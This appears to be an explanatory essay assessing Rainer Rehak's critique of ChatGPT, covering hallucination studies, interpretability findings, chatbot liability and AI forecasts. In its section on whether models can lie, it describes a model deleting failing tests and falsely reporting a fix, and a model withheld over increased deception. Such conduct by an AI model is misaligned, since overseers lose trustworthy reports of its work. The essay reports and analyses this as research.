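# Rainer Rehak's critique of ChatGPT and the hype around generative AI

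## Who Rainer Rehak is and how he entered the ChatGPT debate

Rainer Rehak is a computer scientist in Berlin who argues that ChatGPT and similar programs produce plausible text rather than knowledge. He also says that the stories companies, politicians and journalists tell about these programs mislead the public and hide the organisations that build the programs and decide what to use them for.

Rehak belongs to the research group "Digitalization, Sustainability, and Participation" at the Weizenbaum Institute, which is publicly funded and studies how digital technology changes society. According to his Weizenbaum Institute staff page, *Rainer Rehak*, he studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin and Hong Kong and is also an associated researcher at the Berlin Social Science Center (WZB). Parliaments and courts have called on him as an expert, including the Bundestag (Germany's federal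 parliament) and the Federal Constitutional Court. By June 2026 he had completed a doctorate on IT security and data protection at the Technical University of Berlin, according to *Rainer Rehak* (2026), a speaker's biography from Bits & Bäume, a conference series on digitalisation and sustainability that he helped to start. He also speaks publicly about surveillance. In the Goethe-Institut interview *The government seems to want to demonstrate its ability to act*, he discusses police data and "chat control", a proposed EU law on scanning private messages.

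He also co-chairs FIfF, the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung, an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. So he writes as a campaigner as well as a researcher, and his papers on AI end with political demands.

In *Rainer Rehak*, a short note on his work for the Research Coordination Network on the Digital Economy and the Environment, Rehak says he aims to "demystify overblown promises of technologies like AI and blockchain" and then to advise policymakers using data protection theory. In the German tradition, that theory is concerned less with keeping personal facts secret than with the power an organisation gains when it processes information about people. Rehak combines it with critical computer science, in which computer scientists examine the purposes and assumptions that designers build into their systems. Both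 lead him to look for the organisation behind a machine. In *Zwischen Macht und Mythos* ("Between Power and Myth"), Rehak (2023) compared organisations' use of AI with their use of concrete, differential equations and sniffer dogs, and wrote that the questions that arise are new but not fundamentally different.

### Joseph Weizenbaum and ELIZA

The institute is named after Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008). *New Publication* (2026), the Weizenbaum Institute's announcement of a study of his work, describes him as both a pioneer and a sceptic of computing. In 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Rehak, the program either inserted a term from the user's sentence into a question Weizenbaum had prepared or returned a stock phrase asking the user to go on. A program of this kind can reply to "I am tired" with "Do you enjoy being tired?" without any information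 about tiredness or the person.

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA to show how easily a computer can simulate understanding. To his astonishment, people inside and outside the profession credited the program with empathy and a personality, and he became one of the sharpest critics of exaggerated faith in automation. Researchers call this tendency to ascribe intelligence or consciousness to a program because it imitates human conversation well enough the ELIZA effect. W. Patrick McCray's lecture at the Weizenbaum Institute was part of an anniversary programme titled "60 years of ELIZA, 50 years of computer criticism". The 50 years are counted from 1976, when Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

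Rehak continues this tradition, and he ends the 2023 essay with an appeal to see through the recurring "ELIZA moments". The comparison with ChatGPT is limited, though, because ELIZA followed a small set of hand-written rules, while ChatGPT depends on statistical relations from enormous amounts of text. The ELIZA effect also describes how users react to a program. It is a good reason to distrust one's first impression of a fluent program, but only tests of that program can show how much it can do.

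Other scholars close to the institute drew on the same history. Floyd's *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* (2023) described the major scientific advances between ELIZA and the new chatbots. Her paper came out six weeks before Rehak's essay, and he cites it for the point that chatbots often make false statements. Christoph Neuberger, a communication scholar at the institute, was more impressed by ChatGPT. In *ELIZA, ChatGPT and Democracy*, he found its ability to give elaborate and frequently correct answers to open questions "extremely astounding".

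### Germany after November 2022

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Rehak, the program both gave results that impressed laypeople and was available to anyone with a web browser. Journalists, politicians, business people and private individuals could try AI for themselves instead of relying on reports about it, and the subject became urgent almost overnight.

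German institutions reacted to ChatGPT within months. By 21 April 2023, the Bundestag's office of technology assessment had published a background paper, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023), on how such systems work, how they might be used and what effects they might have. In *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft*, Albrecht reported that many people saw text generators as a threat to the integrity and competence of scientists, but he also saw huge potential for research, including in the qualitative social sciences.

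Germany's data protection authorities also began to examine ChatGPT. FIfF-Kommunikation (2023), the journal of Rehak's association, carried an article about this from the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, alongside articles on the precarious click work behind ChatGPT and the weaknesses of the EU's planned AI Act. Volker Wissing, then federal minister for digital affairs, was concerned with competition. In the *WISSING-Interview*, on a site of his liberal party, the interviewer asked why the innovation had once again come from the United States. Wissing replied that Germany was among the leaders in AI development, warned against excessive regulation and called for European AI applications on a trustworthy legal basis.

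Negotiators in Brussels agreed on the AI Act in early December 2023, days before Rehak's essay appeared. German politicians had by then spent a year arguing over whether to restrain generative AI or catch up with it. Rehak objected to how both sides described the technology.

### The terms of the argument

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it with an automated procedure that processes very large amounts of text and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps until the output reaches the quality they want. Rehak puts "trained" in quotation marks and prefers to say that developers "pre-configure" a model. He rejects the word "self-learning" because it makes a machine sound human.

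Rehak contrasts language models with older symbolic systems, in which a programmer explicitly enters facts, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A language model contains only a statistical relation between the words "capital", "Germany" and "Berlin", and nobody can read this relation directly from its many parameters. He starts from this difference when he argues that the output should not be called knowledge.

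Generative AI systems produce new text, images or sound, as opposed to systems that only detect or sort. Rehak is inconsistent about whether translation counts as generative AI. In 2023 he gave automatic translation as an example of AI that generates text. In *Unverhältnismäßige KI?* ("Disproportionate AI?"), Rehak (2026) stated that translation already works in practice but does not rest on generative AI, yet two pages later he listed help with translation among the sensible uses of language models. This classification affects his verdict, because the record of generative AI looks worse if translation is excluded.

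A narrow AI system serves one area of tasks. Rehak's example is a program that controls the cooling of a data centre but cannot put together a music playlist. He places every existing system in this class, including language models, although people use the same language model for letters, program code, summaries and much else. He did not answer that objection in the 2023 essay. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) responded that "general purpose" is a misleading marketing term, since a model will respond to any request but a person needs considerable knowledge to judge whether the response is useful. In 2026 he added that using language models for all sorts of tasks does not prove that they solve those tasks reliably. This answer broadens his definition of a narrow system from one that can do only one kind of thing to include one that does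 many kinds of things without enough reliability.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do every kind of intellectual work. Most definitions cover only what the system can do, but Rehak's also requires creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. Under his definition, a machine that outperformed every human expert in every field but felt nothing would not be AGI. So when he writes that no AGI exists, readers learn little about how capable current systems are. In 2026 he also gave "artificial superintelligence" as another name for AGI, though other writers usually reserve that term for systems far beyond human ability.

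### His texts from 2021 to 2026

Rehak was writing about the language of technology before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 he published a political critique of the hopes for blockchain. "The Language Labyrinth", his chapter on the terminology of AI, appeared in 2021 in *AI for Everyone?*, edited by Pieter Verdegem. He refers back to it in all his later texts on the subject. He cites it for the claim that acting requires intention, a conscious decision and responsibility, and for the history of the word "autonomous", which engineers originally used to mean only that a machine had some flexibility in how it reached a goal set by someone else. In 2022 he contributed to an AI-themed issue of FIfF's journal.

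Rehak published the first of his three main texts on the ChatGPT debate, an essay, on 14 December 2023 in Soziopolis, an online social science magazine. In it he discusses eight "narratives", his word for recurring public stories about what AI is or will do. According to these stories, AI decides things by itself, makes claims to truth, possesses knowledge, predicts the future, is neutral, solves political problems without politics, will soon belong to everyone and will destroy jobs on a massive scale. He also promotes his own term, "Zeitgeist AI", for the habit of calling almost any digital technology AI.

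In June 2025, Rehak presented the argument to an international audience at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Athens. The FAccT paper is largely an English reworking of the essay, with eleven narratives instead of eight. Rehak gave autonomy its own section and added two narratives that had become more common since the essay, that language models are "general purpose" systems and that AI will be a "game-changer" for sustainability. The paper also appeared that September in *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden* (2025), an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, and in January 2026 on the preprint server arXiv.

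The third text is a written statement on infrastructure and value chains. Rehak presented it on 5 March 2026 at a hearing of the commission of inquiry on AI set up by the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. The Weizenbaum Institute published it as a discussion paper in July 2026.

The three texts share much of their wording and are best read as successive versions of one argument. Each begins with nearly the same sentences about the release of ChatGPT, and in each Rehak quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 that newspapers announced every day that computers would soon take over people's jobs. The technical descriptions were sometimes out of date. In the 2025 paper, Rehak still named "PaLM/Bard" as Google's language model, more than a year after Google had replaced both with Gemini. He corrected this in a 2026 statement, where he also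 discussed AI agents and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He argued that neither changes the basic problems, and that reasoning models add to total energy consumption because in some cases they need 500 times as much energy.

His position hardened on some points. In 2023 he described artificial neural networks, the technique behind language models, as a greatly simplified imitation of the connections between neurons in the brain. In 2026 he wrote that they have practically nothing in common with the brain. He at first saw no "reliable" indications that anyone could build AGI with current computer architectures, and by 2026 he saw no indications at all. He had earlier described all existing systems as narrow AI, and he now included every system that is currently "conceivable".

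The largest change concerns economics and resources. Rehak had listed rising energy consumption among the dangers of AI since 2023, but in the 2025 paper he expressly left the resource use of AI systems out of his discussion of sustainability, saying that other researchers were already studying it intensively. He was asking then whether AI could rescue the climate. For the commission, he examined AI's own consumption of electricity, water and raw materials and weighed it against the economic benefit. In the earlier texts he had asked who gains and who loses when companies automate work, but he now doubted that generative AI pays at all and wrote that no viable business model for it was in sight.

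This change is partly due to the commission's questions, which covered electricity and water, binding efficiency rules, data spaces and the supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich. He explains that he chose his emphasis accordingly, but his recommendations go further than the questions required. He argues that efficiency rules are not enough because making queries more efficient encourages people to make more of them, so total consumption can still rise. He therefore proposes absolute limits on consumption and an order of priority that puts climate research and medicine first and entertainment near the end.

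Rehak is more cautious about whether the uses of AI justify its ecological footprint. He grants that useful applications exist, though only to a very limited extent, and says the question cannot be answered in the statement. Even so, he advises the state to treat generative AI as a high-risk technology and to spend its money on alternative cloud infrastructure and open standards instead. That advice depends mainly on his economic forecast, and so on how well he judges what the systems can do.

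On 6 June 2026, three months after the hearing, he returned to his criticism of language in a short talk at the Bits & Bäume summit about Lavender, an Israeli military system. He argued that the phrase "AI-enabled targeted killing" is misleading and conceals the actual goal of such systems, which in his view is to harm civilians.

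## Does ChatGPT know anything, or only produce plausible text?

Rehak argues that ChatGPT contains no knowledge, based on how the program generates text. His description of that process is broadly right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws.

### From word statistics to plausible text

During training, Rehak explains, the software calculates a space with many dimensions that stores the "distance" between words. When a user types a request (the prompt), the program calculates a next word from it, appends that word and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. In 2023 he wrote that the program determines the most likely next word. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) changed this to "a very likely next word", which is more accurate because chatbots include an element of chance. In *Wie radikal sind die Wirkungen der neuen KI* ("How Radical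 Are the Effects of the New AI"), the computer scientists Mattern and Wagner (2026) explain that a setting called temperature controls how often the program chooses a word other than the most likely one, with dull text at the lowest setting and deranged text at the highest.

Take Rehak's example of the German capital, and suppose a user types "The capital of Germany is". A model might then produce the following list, in which all the numbers are invented:

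| Next word | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| Berlin | 92% |
| a | 3% |
| Bonn | 2% |
| the | 1% |
| all other words | 2% |

With these numbers the program would continue with "Berlin" 46 times out of 50 on average, and with "Bonn" once. Bonn was the West German capital, so plenty of older texts connect the words. If "Bonn" comes up, the program calculates the next word from "The capital of Germany is Bonn" and may go on to mention the Rhine. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words:

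P(answer | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × …

Each factor measures how well a word fits the text before it. No factor measures whether the sentence is true.

A symbolic database, by contrast, stores the fact as an explicit entry, "Hauptstadt(Deutschland)=Berlin" ("Hauptstadt" means capital). The query returns "Berlin" every time, and a query about a missing country returns nothing. Rehak concludes that meaning plays a part in the database but "technically cannot matter" to the language model. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because a database with "Bonn" in that entry would return "Bonn" just as consistently, and it understands what a city is no better than a language model does. There are good reasons to trust the database more, since people can read and correct its entries and it does not guess when one is missing, but these advantages concern reliability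 rather than meaning.

Rehak argues that truth is not a criterion for the output and "cannot easily become so". The style is usually impeccable because the training texts are mostly well written. He therefore sees little reason to marvel that ChatGPT can "even" write poems or academic articles, since developers optimise these models for form and, in his view, the technology can do nothing else. He cites a 2023 essay by Paola Lopez in the magazine *Merkur* for this distinction between form and content. He also uses the term "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, for a system that strings words together by statistical rules without understanding them. He writes that each answer is, mathematically, a variation on a statistical average text for the prompt.

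Fluency is therefore no evidence that an answer is correct. In the 2026 statement, Rehak recalls a language model that Meta had trained only on scientific articles. The model reproduced the tone of these good sources but not their accuracy. Its answers were convincing but full of gross errors, so Meta took it offline in 2022, soon after its release.

### Why such a model "cannot make mistakes"

Rehak writes that, strictly speaking, language models cannot "make mistakes", because the word sequences in the source texts are just as they are. Yet in the same passage he complains of platitudes and invented facts, and much of his 2026 statement lists errors. These positions can be reconciled. He sees the program's function as reproducing relations between words, so an occasional "Bonn" is a proper output even though it is false for a user who wants to know the capital. On this reading, the mistake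 lies with the company that offers the program as a source of information, which is where Rehak wants to place it.

The remark fits ChatGPT less well than it fits a model that has only learned to continue raw text, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers. Rehak mentions this kind of refinement, but only as an example of work that companies outsource to the global South. The refinement also changes the goal of the training to producing answers that people rate as good, which a model can fail to do.

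Rehak's argument conflates three questions that need separate evidence: how developers train a model, what the trained model represents internally, and how often its answers are right. A network trained only to predict words could still store facts if they improve its predictions. A network that stores many facts could still often give wrong answers.

### What a model represents internally

Mattern and Wagner agree with much of Rehak's description. They write that a language model contains no database of facts or rules and has no concept of truth, so fabrications are inherent in the system. But they also describe abstract concepts inside the network, each spread over several artificial neurons. Paris and London lie close together in the space of learned word meanings, which is why texts about London help the model to continue a sentence about Paris. In their most telling example, modern models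 add correctly without a built-in calculator, over a range containing far more sums than any training text could list, so they must have learned some regularities of addition. Their results get worse as the numbers get larger, so they have not learned the school method, which works for numbers of any length.

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked directly for such representations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A system that only tracks which words occur together could do the same if "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often do. But the researchers found a pattern of activity that represented Texas. The word "Dallas" activated this pattern, which then contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the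 Texas pattern with the one for California, without changing the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is stronger evidence than a correct answer would be, because the researchers changed an intermediate step and the result changed as expected if the model was using that step. They also found a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this step, so word association was part of the process. The evidence is limited because the researchers were studying their own company's model and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

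The experiment contradicts Rehak's 2025 claim that in digital systems "intention and an internal representation are not present at all". He was discussing whether machines can act, and he may have meant the kind of picture of a situation that a person has before making a decision, but the claim is wrong as a general statement about what these networks contain. Claude 3.5 Haiku knew that Austin is the capital of Texas, if knowing a fact means holding it in a form that can be combined with another fact to answer a question. If knowing requires awareness, the experiment doesn't show whether the model knew it.

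### How often the answers are wrong

Rehak supports his doubts about reliability with three tests. All three found serious problems, but he describes each of them inaccurately.

Rehak calls a trial for the Australian financial regulator ASIC "large-scale" and systematic, and says it ran over the course of 2024. ASIC, quoted by interest.co.nz, describes a proof of concept that Amazon's cloud division ran between 15 January and 16 February 2024 on a sample of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. According to Riotact (2024), the model was Meta's Llama2-70B, and ASIC staff received the same task and instructions. Reviewers then marked the summaries and found wrong information, missing nuance and misplaced emphasis in some that turned out to be the machine's. The human summaries scored 81% and the machine's 47%, according to Cam Wilson's *Crikey* article, which Rehak cites.

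The trial compared the model's work with human work, a strength that the two later tests lack. But it tested only one model, from 2023, and the team had little time to optimise it, as iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* mentions. ASIC expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. The result was two years old when Rehak cited it in March 2026, and he did not name the model.

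The second test comes from the BBC. Rehak wrongly says that the BBC worked "with Apple", probably because the headline of the article he cites mentions an earlier "fiasco" involving Apple's AI software. Owen (2025) reported that the BBC gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news, and had its own journalists review the answers. Rehak gives the correct numbers, which match those in Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). Of all answers, 51% had significant issues. Factual errors were introduced in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content, and 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or did not exist. The 51% covers more than factual errors, because the journalists also marked answers down for problems such as missing context or mixing opinion with fact.

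The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise with the BBC on a larger scale. Rehak reports that 40% of the chatbots' answers were wrong, but that figure is not among the main results in the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of the same four assistants gave to a common set of 30 questions in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, which affected 31%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, half of Rehak's figure, although that excludes smaller inaccuracies.

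Rehak's 40% figure probably comes from a Deutsche Welle article, which NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association, republished as *Artificial intelligence*. The article says that chatbots invent "up to 40 percent" of their answers, whereas Rehak gives a regular 40%. It introduces the EBU in almost the same words as he does. It also lists Claude among the chatbots, though the broadcasters did not test Claude.

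In the study, 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Nearly all of that gap came from sourcing, as the four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, at 18% to 22%. Results also varied by question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of the answers on how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had significant issues, compared with 47% of those on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April 2025, which illustrates Rehak's point about form and content better than any of his own examples.

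The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with them for readers, and they did not put the same questions to human journalists. But they also reported that, among answers BBC staff assessed, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the second round used free versions and the first had used some paid ones. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. Rehak cites both studies but does not mention the improvement.

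Rehak also cites the case of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who looked up his own name in Copilot in 2024. The chatbot described him as a convicted child abuser. Bernklau had regularly reported on trials for such crimes, so his name often appeared near words about abuse. Rehak comments that statistical closeness between words does not automatically mean a connection in meaning. The case fits his explanation well, because the accusation used words that often appeared near Bernklau's name but gave him the role of offender instead of reporter. But it cannot prove that models rely only on word proximity. A system that represents people and their roles, and sometimes confuses them, could produce the same false accusation.

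### Why models guess

Rehak wrote in 2026 that it is fundamentally unclear how anyone could limit fabrications in such statistical systems. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had already proposed an explanation and a partial remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). Part of their explanation supports Rehak. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of such facts occur only once in the training text, a model that has only learned to predict text will get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

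The other part is how models are tested afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

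The broadcasters' results fit this account. Of 3,113 questions in the full EBU and BBC data, the assistants declined to answer 17, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first BBC round. The report also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, while false information on news topics became more common. Some of the errors that Rehak attributes to the architecture of language models thus come from decisions about how to train and test them. Developers can change those decisions, but their chatbots would then decline to answer more often. Rehak should welcome this explanation, since he wants people to look for the organisation behind a machine.

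The Anthropic researchers found a mechanism inside Claude that a developer could work on. By default, the model tended to decline questions about people, but a signal for familiar names switched this tendency off. The signal could come on for a familiar name even when the model had little information about the person, and the model then invented an answer.

### Reasoning models and machine-checked proofs

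Rehak claimed in 2026 that the basic problems remain in reasoning models and in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search. He offers no test to support this claim, but writes that benefits and problems grow together.

Reasoning models still generate one word after another, but developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model produces many attempts, a program tests them, and the training makes the kind of steps that led to correct results more likely. Correctness has therefore become a criterion in these fields. Rehak had not ruled this out, writing only that it could not "easily" happen, but his 2026 verdict does not take it into account.

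In October 2026, after Rehak had published, OpenAI released an AI-produced refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a certain logic problem is for computers. It came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another central problem in the field, also with a Lean version. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction.

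The proofs are reliable because of Lean, a symbolic system of the older kind, and a defender of Rehak could reply that the language model only supplies candidates. But Lean can only accept or reject a proof that someone or something else has found. If a correct proof that all but five contestants failed to find counts as a variation on a statistical average text, then any text does. The proofs refute the claim that the technology can produce only form, though they do not show that the models understand mathematics as a person does.

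Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker, and Rehak's warning still applies to them. The EBU and BBC report documents errors on law and politics that a reader could not detect from the wording. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law does not regulate it. Gemini wrote that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the change concerned their sale and supply. In reply to a Portuguese question about who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again in May 2025, a month before the test. Sometimes such errors came from outdated sources. In other cases the assistant cited a current page but misreported it, so access to correct sources does not by itself prevent errors.

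## How the language of AI marketing misleads, and whether the promises are empty

When a chatbot invents a fact, people often say that "the AI" claimed or decided something. Rehak objects to the term "AI" because it can mean almost any technology, and to verbs like "claimed" and "decided" because they present a product as an actor. He also thinks that politicians and companies base economic promises on this mistaken view.

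### Zeitgeist AI

In the 2023 essay, Rehak illustrates "Zeitgeist AI" with things that politicians call AI but that he thinks contain little or none, including robot dogs, climate models, table reservation systems and programs that match jobseekers with vacancies. His main evidence is a 2022 Bundestag report on public administration, which noted that projects were often labelled "AI-based" although they used conventional information technology.

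The label "AI" matters to anyone who has to buy or regulate such a system. An official can check a conventional program by reading its rules, but has to test a language model on many cases. A debate about "AI" that covers both kinds of system will lead to regulations that don't fit either one.

However, the Bundestag report describes projects from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show that the label is still as misleading now that many products contain a language model. Marketing is also not the only cause of the vagueness. In *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz*, the sociologists Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023) also call AI an imprecise umbrella term, but they point out that researchers have applied it to very different methods since the 1950s. Self-driving cars, which Rehak also lists, are a poor example because he acknowledges elsewhere that they use AI to detect objects.

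### Who decides when "the AI decides"

Rehak distinguishes acting from behaviour. In the 2025 paper, he names five conditions for agency: an intention of one's own, an inner representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. He argues that AI systems do not meet them. People set the goals, and the same input leads to the same output unless developers have built in chance. "The AI rejected the application" therefore hides the role of the bank or authority that bought the program, set its thresholds and chose to follow its results.

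Some of these conditions exclude less than Rehak thinks. The experiment with Claude's internal pattern for Texas found a simple inner representation. Employees also pursue goals that someone else has set, and many philosophers believe that people could act freely even if their brains followed fixed laws. That leaves the conscious decision as the main obstacle, and there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. Requiring responsibility also makes the argument partly circular, since Rehak uses the lack of agency to show that the organisation, not the machine, is responsible.

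Rehak makes a similar point about autonomy. In ordinary language, an autonomous person makes informed decisions without coercion, which is far more than engineers originally meant by the word. He would therefore replace "autonomous driving" with "automated driving". The correction is sensible, but "automated" doesn't indicate how much freedom a machine has. In Rehak's sense, the word covers both a conveyor belt and a program that chooses its own steps and works for hours without help. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise the program needs to know the difference.

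The Air Canada case best illustrates his view of responsibility. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's rules did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through a link in the chatbot's answer.

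British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when it was part of the airline's website. Customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

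In his 2026 statement, Rehak simplifies the case. He writes that the discount did not exist, although it did for people who applied before they travelled. He also reports that the airline is liable for everything the chatbot says, whereas the tribunal based its decision on negligence and on Moffatt's reasonable trust in the answer. But the case supports his main point even without his theory of agency. A human employee meets all five of his conditions for agency, and Air Canada would still have been responsible for the employee's advice. Companies should therefore be responsible for their chatbots even if philosophers one day conclude that machines can act.

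### Whether a model can lie

Rehak also claims that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con". A liar knows the truth and deliberately says something else, and an impostor knows who he is and pretends to be someone else. According to Rehak, a language model cannot even talk careless nonsense or manipulate anyone strategically, because that would require at least an inner state, a motivation and a model of the other person's mind. He argues that complaints about false statements should go to the company that runs the system.

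Rehak has not kept strictly to this position. In 2026 he cited Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues' *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), which argues that the program produces text with no concern for truth. That is close to the careless nonsense Rehak had ruled out.

Other researchers define deception by behaviour. In *AI Deception* (2023), Peter Park and colleagues apply the word to systems that regularly cause false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. This can be tested without settling whether the system is conscious. For example, a developer might ask a model to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the model might delete the failing tests and report that it has repaired the program. A single false report could be an accident, but accident would not explain false reports that are common when the truth would lower the model's score and rare otherwise.

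Companies now treat such behaviour as a reason not to sell a product. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included increased deception, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal.

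Rehak could accept all of OpenAI's test results and still reserve the word "lie" for beings with a conscious intention, so that part of the dispute is only about wording. His claim that models have no motivation and produce variations on an average text is a factual one. On that view, false statements should mostly reflect gaps and errors in the training text. On the behavioural view, they should also become more frequent when they are rewarded or when nobody seems to be checking. Better sources help with gaps, but a developer who has rewarded false reports has to change the rewards and monitor what the model does.

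A company that took Rehak's description literally would have no reason to look for strategic deception, and could miss a problem that OpenAI considered serious enough to stop a release. This does not affect his point about responsibility, since OpenAI both trained the model and decided to hold it back.

### What politicians promised

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's federal minister for digital affairs, called AI a new paradigm at a press conference on an "Industrial AI Cloud" on 4 November 2025. He said machines were for the first time surpassing people in intelligence, the quality that had made humans unique. He compared the change to the Enlightenment's shift from dogma to reason, and predicted that AI would profoundly and permanently change every business model and every industry.

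Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had made a more precise forecast in her May 2025 speech on the EU budget, saying she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 rather than around 2050, as people had previously thought. According to Rehak, the Commission's reply to a request for documents in October 2025 showed that such statements relied mainly on blog posts and remarks from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The following month, scientists demanded in an open letter that von der Leyen retract the claim.

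Rehak is right that a public authority should not take a forecast from the companies that sell the product, but that alone does not make the forecast wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, had underestimated AI most, along with the general public. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually arrived in six to 18 months. Todd himself had expected fast progress, and 18 months is a short period, but so far his comparison gives little support to the idea that the companies' forecasts were empty.

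Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski explain why such promises keep returning. A promise about a technology attracts researchers, investors and public money before anyone has much experience of using the technology, and so helps bring it about. To work, the promise must have a plausible connection to current research. On this account, politicians' promises go beyond simple description but are not wholly invented, and one has to check separately which parts have come true.

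### Is "general purpose" only a marketing term?

Rehak argues that the economic promises assume a superintelligence that does not exist, and that narrow systems will very probably have only selective and incremental effects. He therefore rejects the term "general purpose" for language models. He grants that they may be useful for entertainment, artistic inspiration, help with programming and the mass production of spam, but calls this "a far cry" from general purpose.

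The term "general-purpose AI" also has a legal meaning. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it imposes duties on the companies that provide such models. Someone who wants to hold those companies responsible, as Rehak does, has a practical reason to keep the category.

The range of tasks is also now much wider than his list. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, reports that people use the program mostly for practical advice, information and writing. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. He adds that in September it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, although formal validation could take several years.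 Rehak had written that year that the promised "PhD level intelligence" had not come and that lasting successes beyond brief spectacles were still missing, but this no longer holds for mathematics.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

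A buyer would not call a model reliable if it succeeds only half the time. According to Todd, the time horizon for an 80% success rate was only about three hours in April 2026. Models were also much weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

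"General purpose" is accurate if it means that one model can do many kinds of work, but it misleads customers who take it to mean that the model does them all equally well. Wildberger's claim about surpassing human intelligence has the same weakness, because it holds for mathematics but not for designing useful tests.

### Revenue without proof of profit

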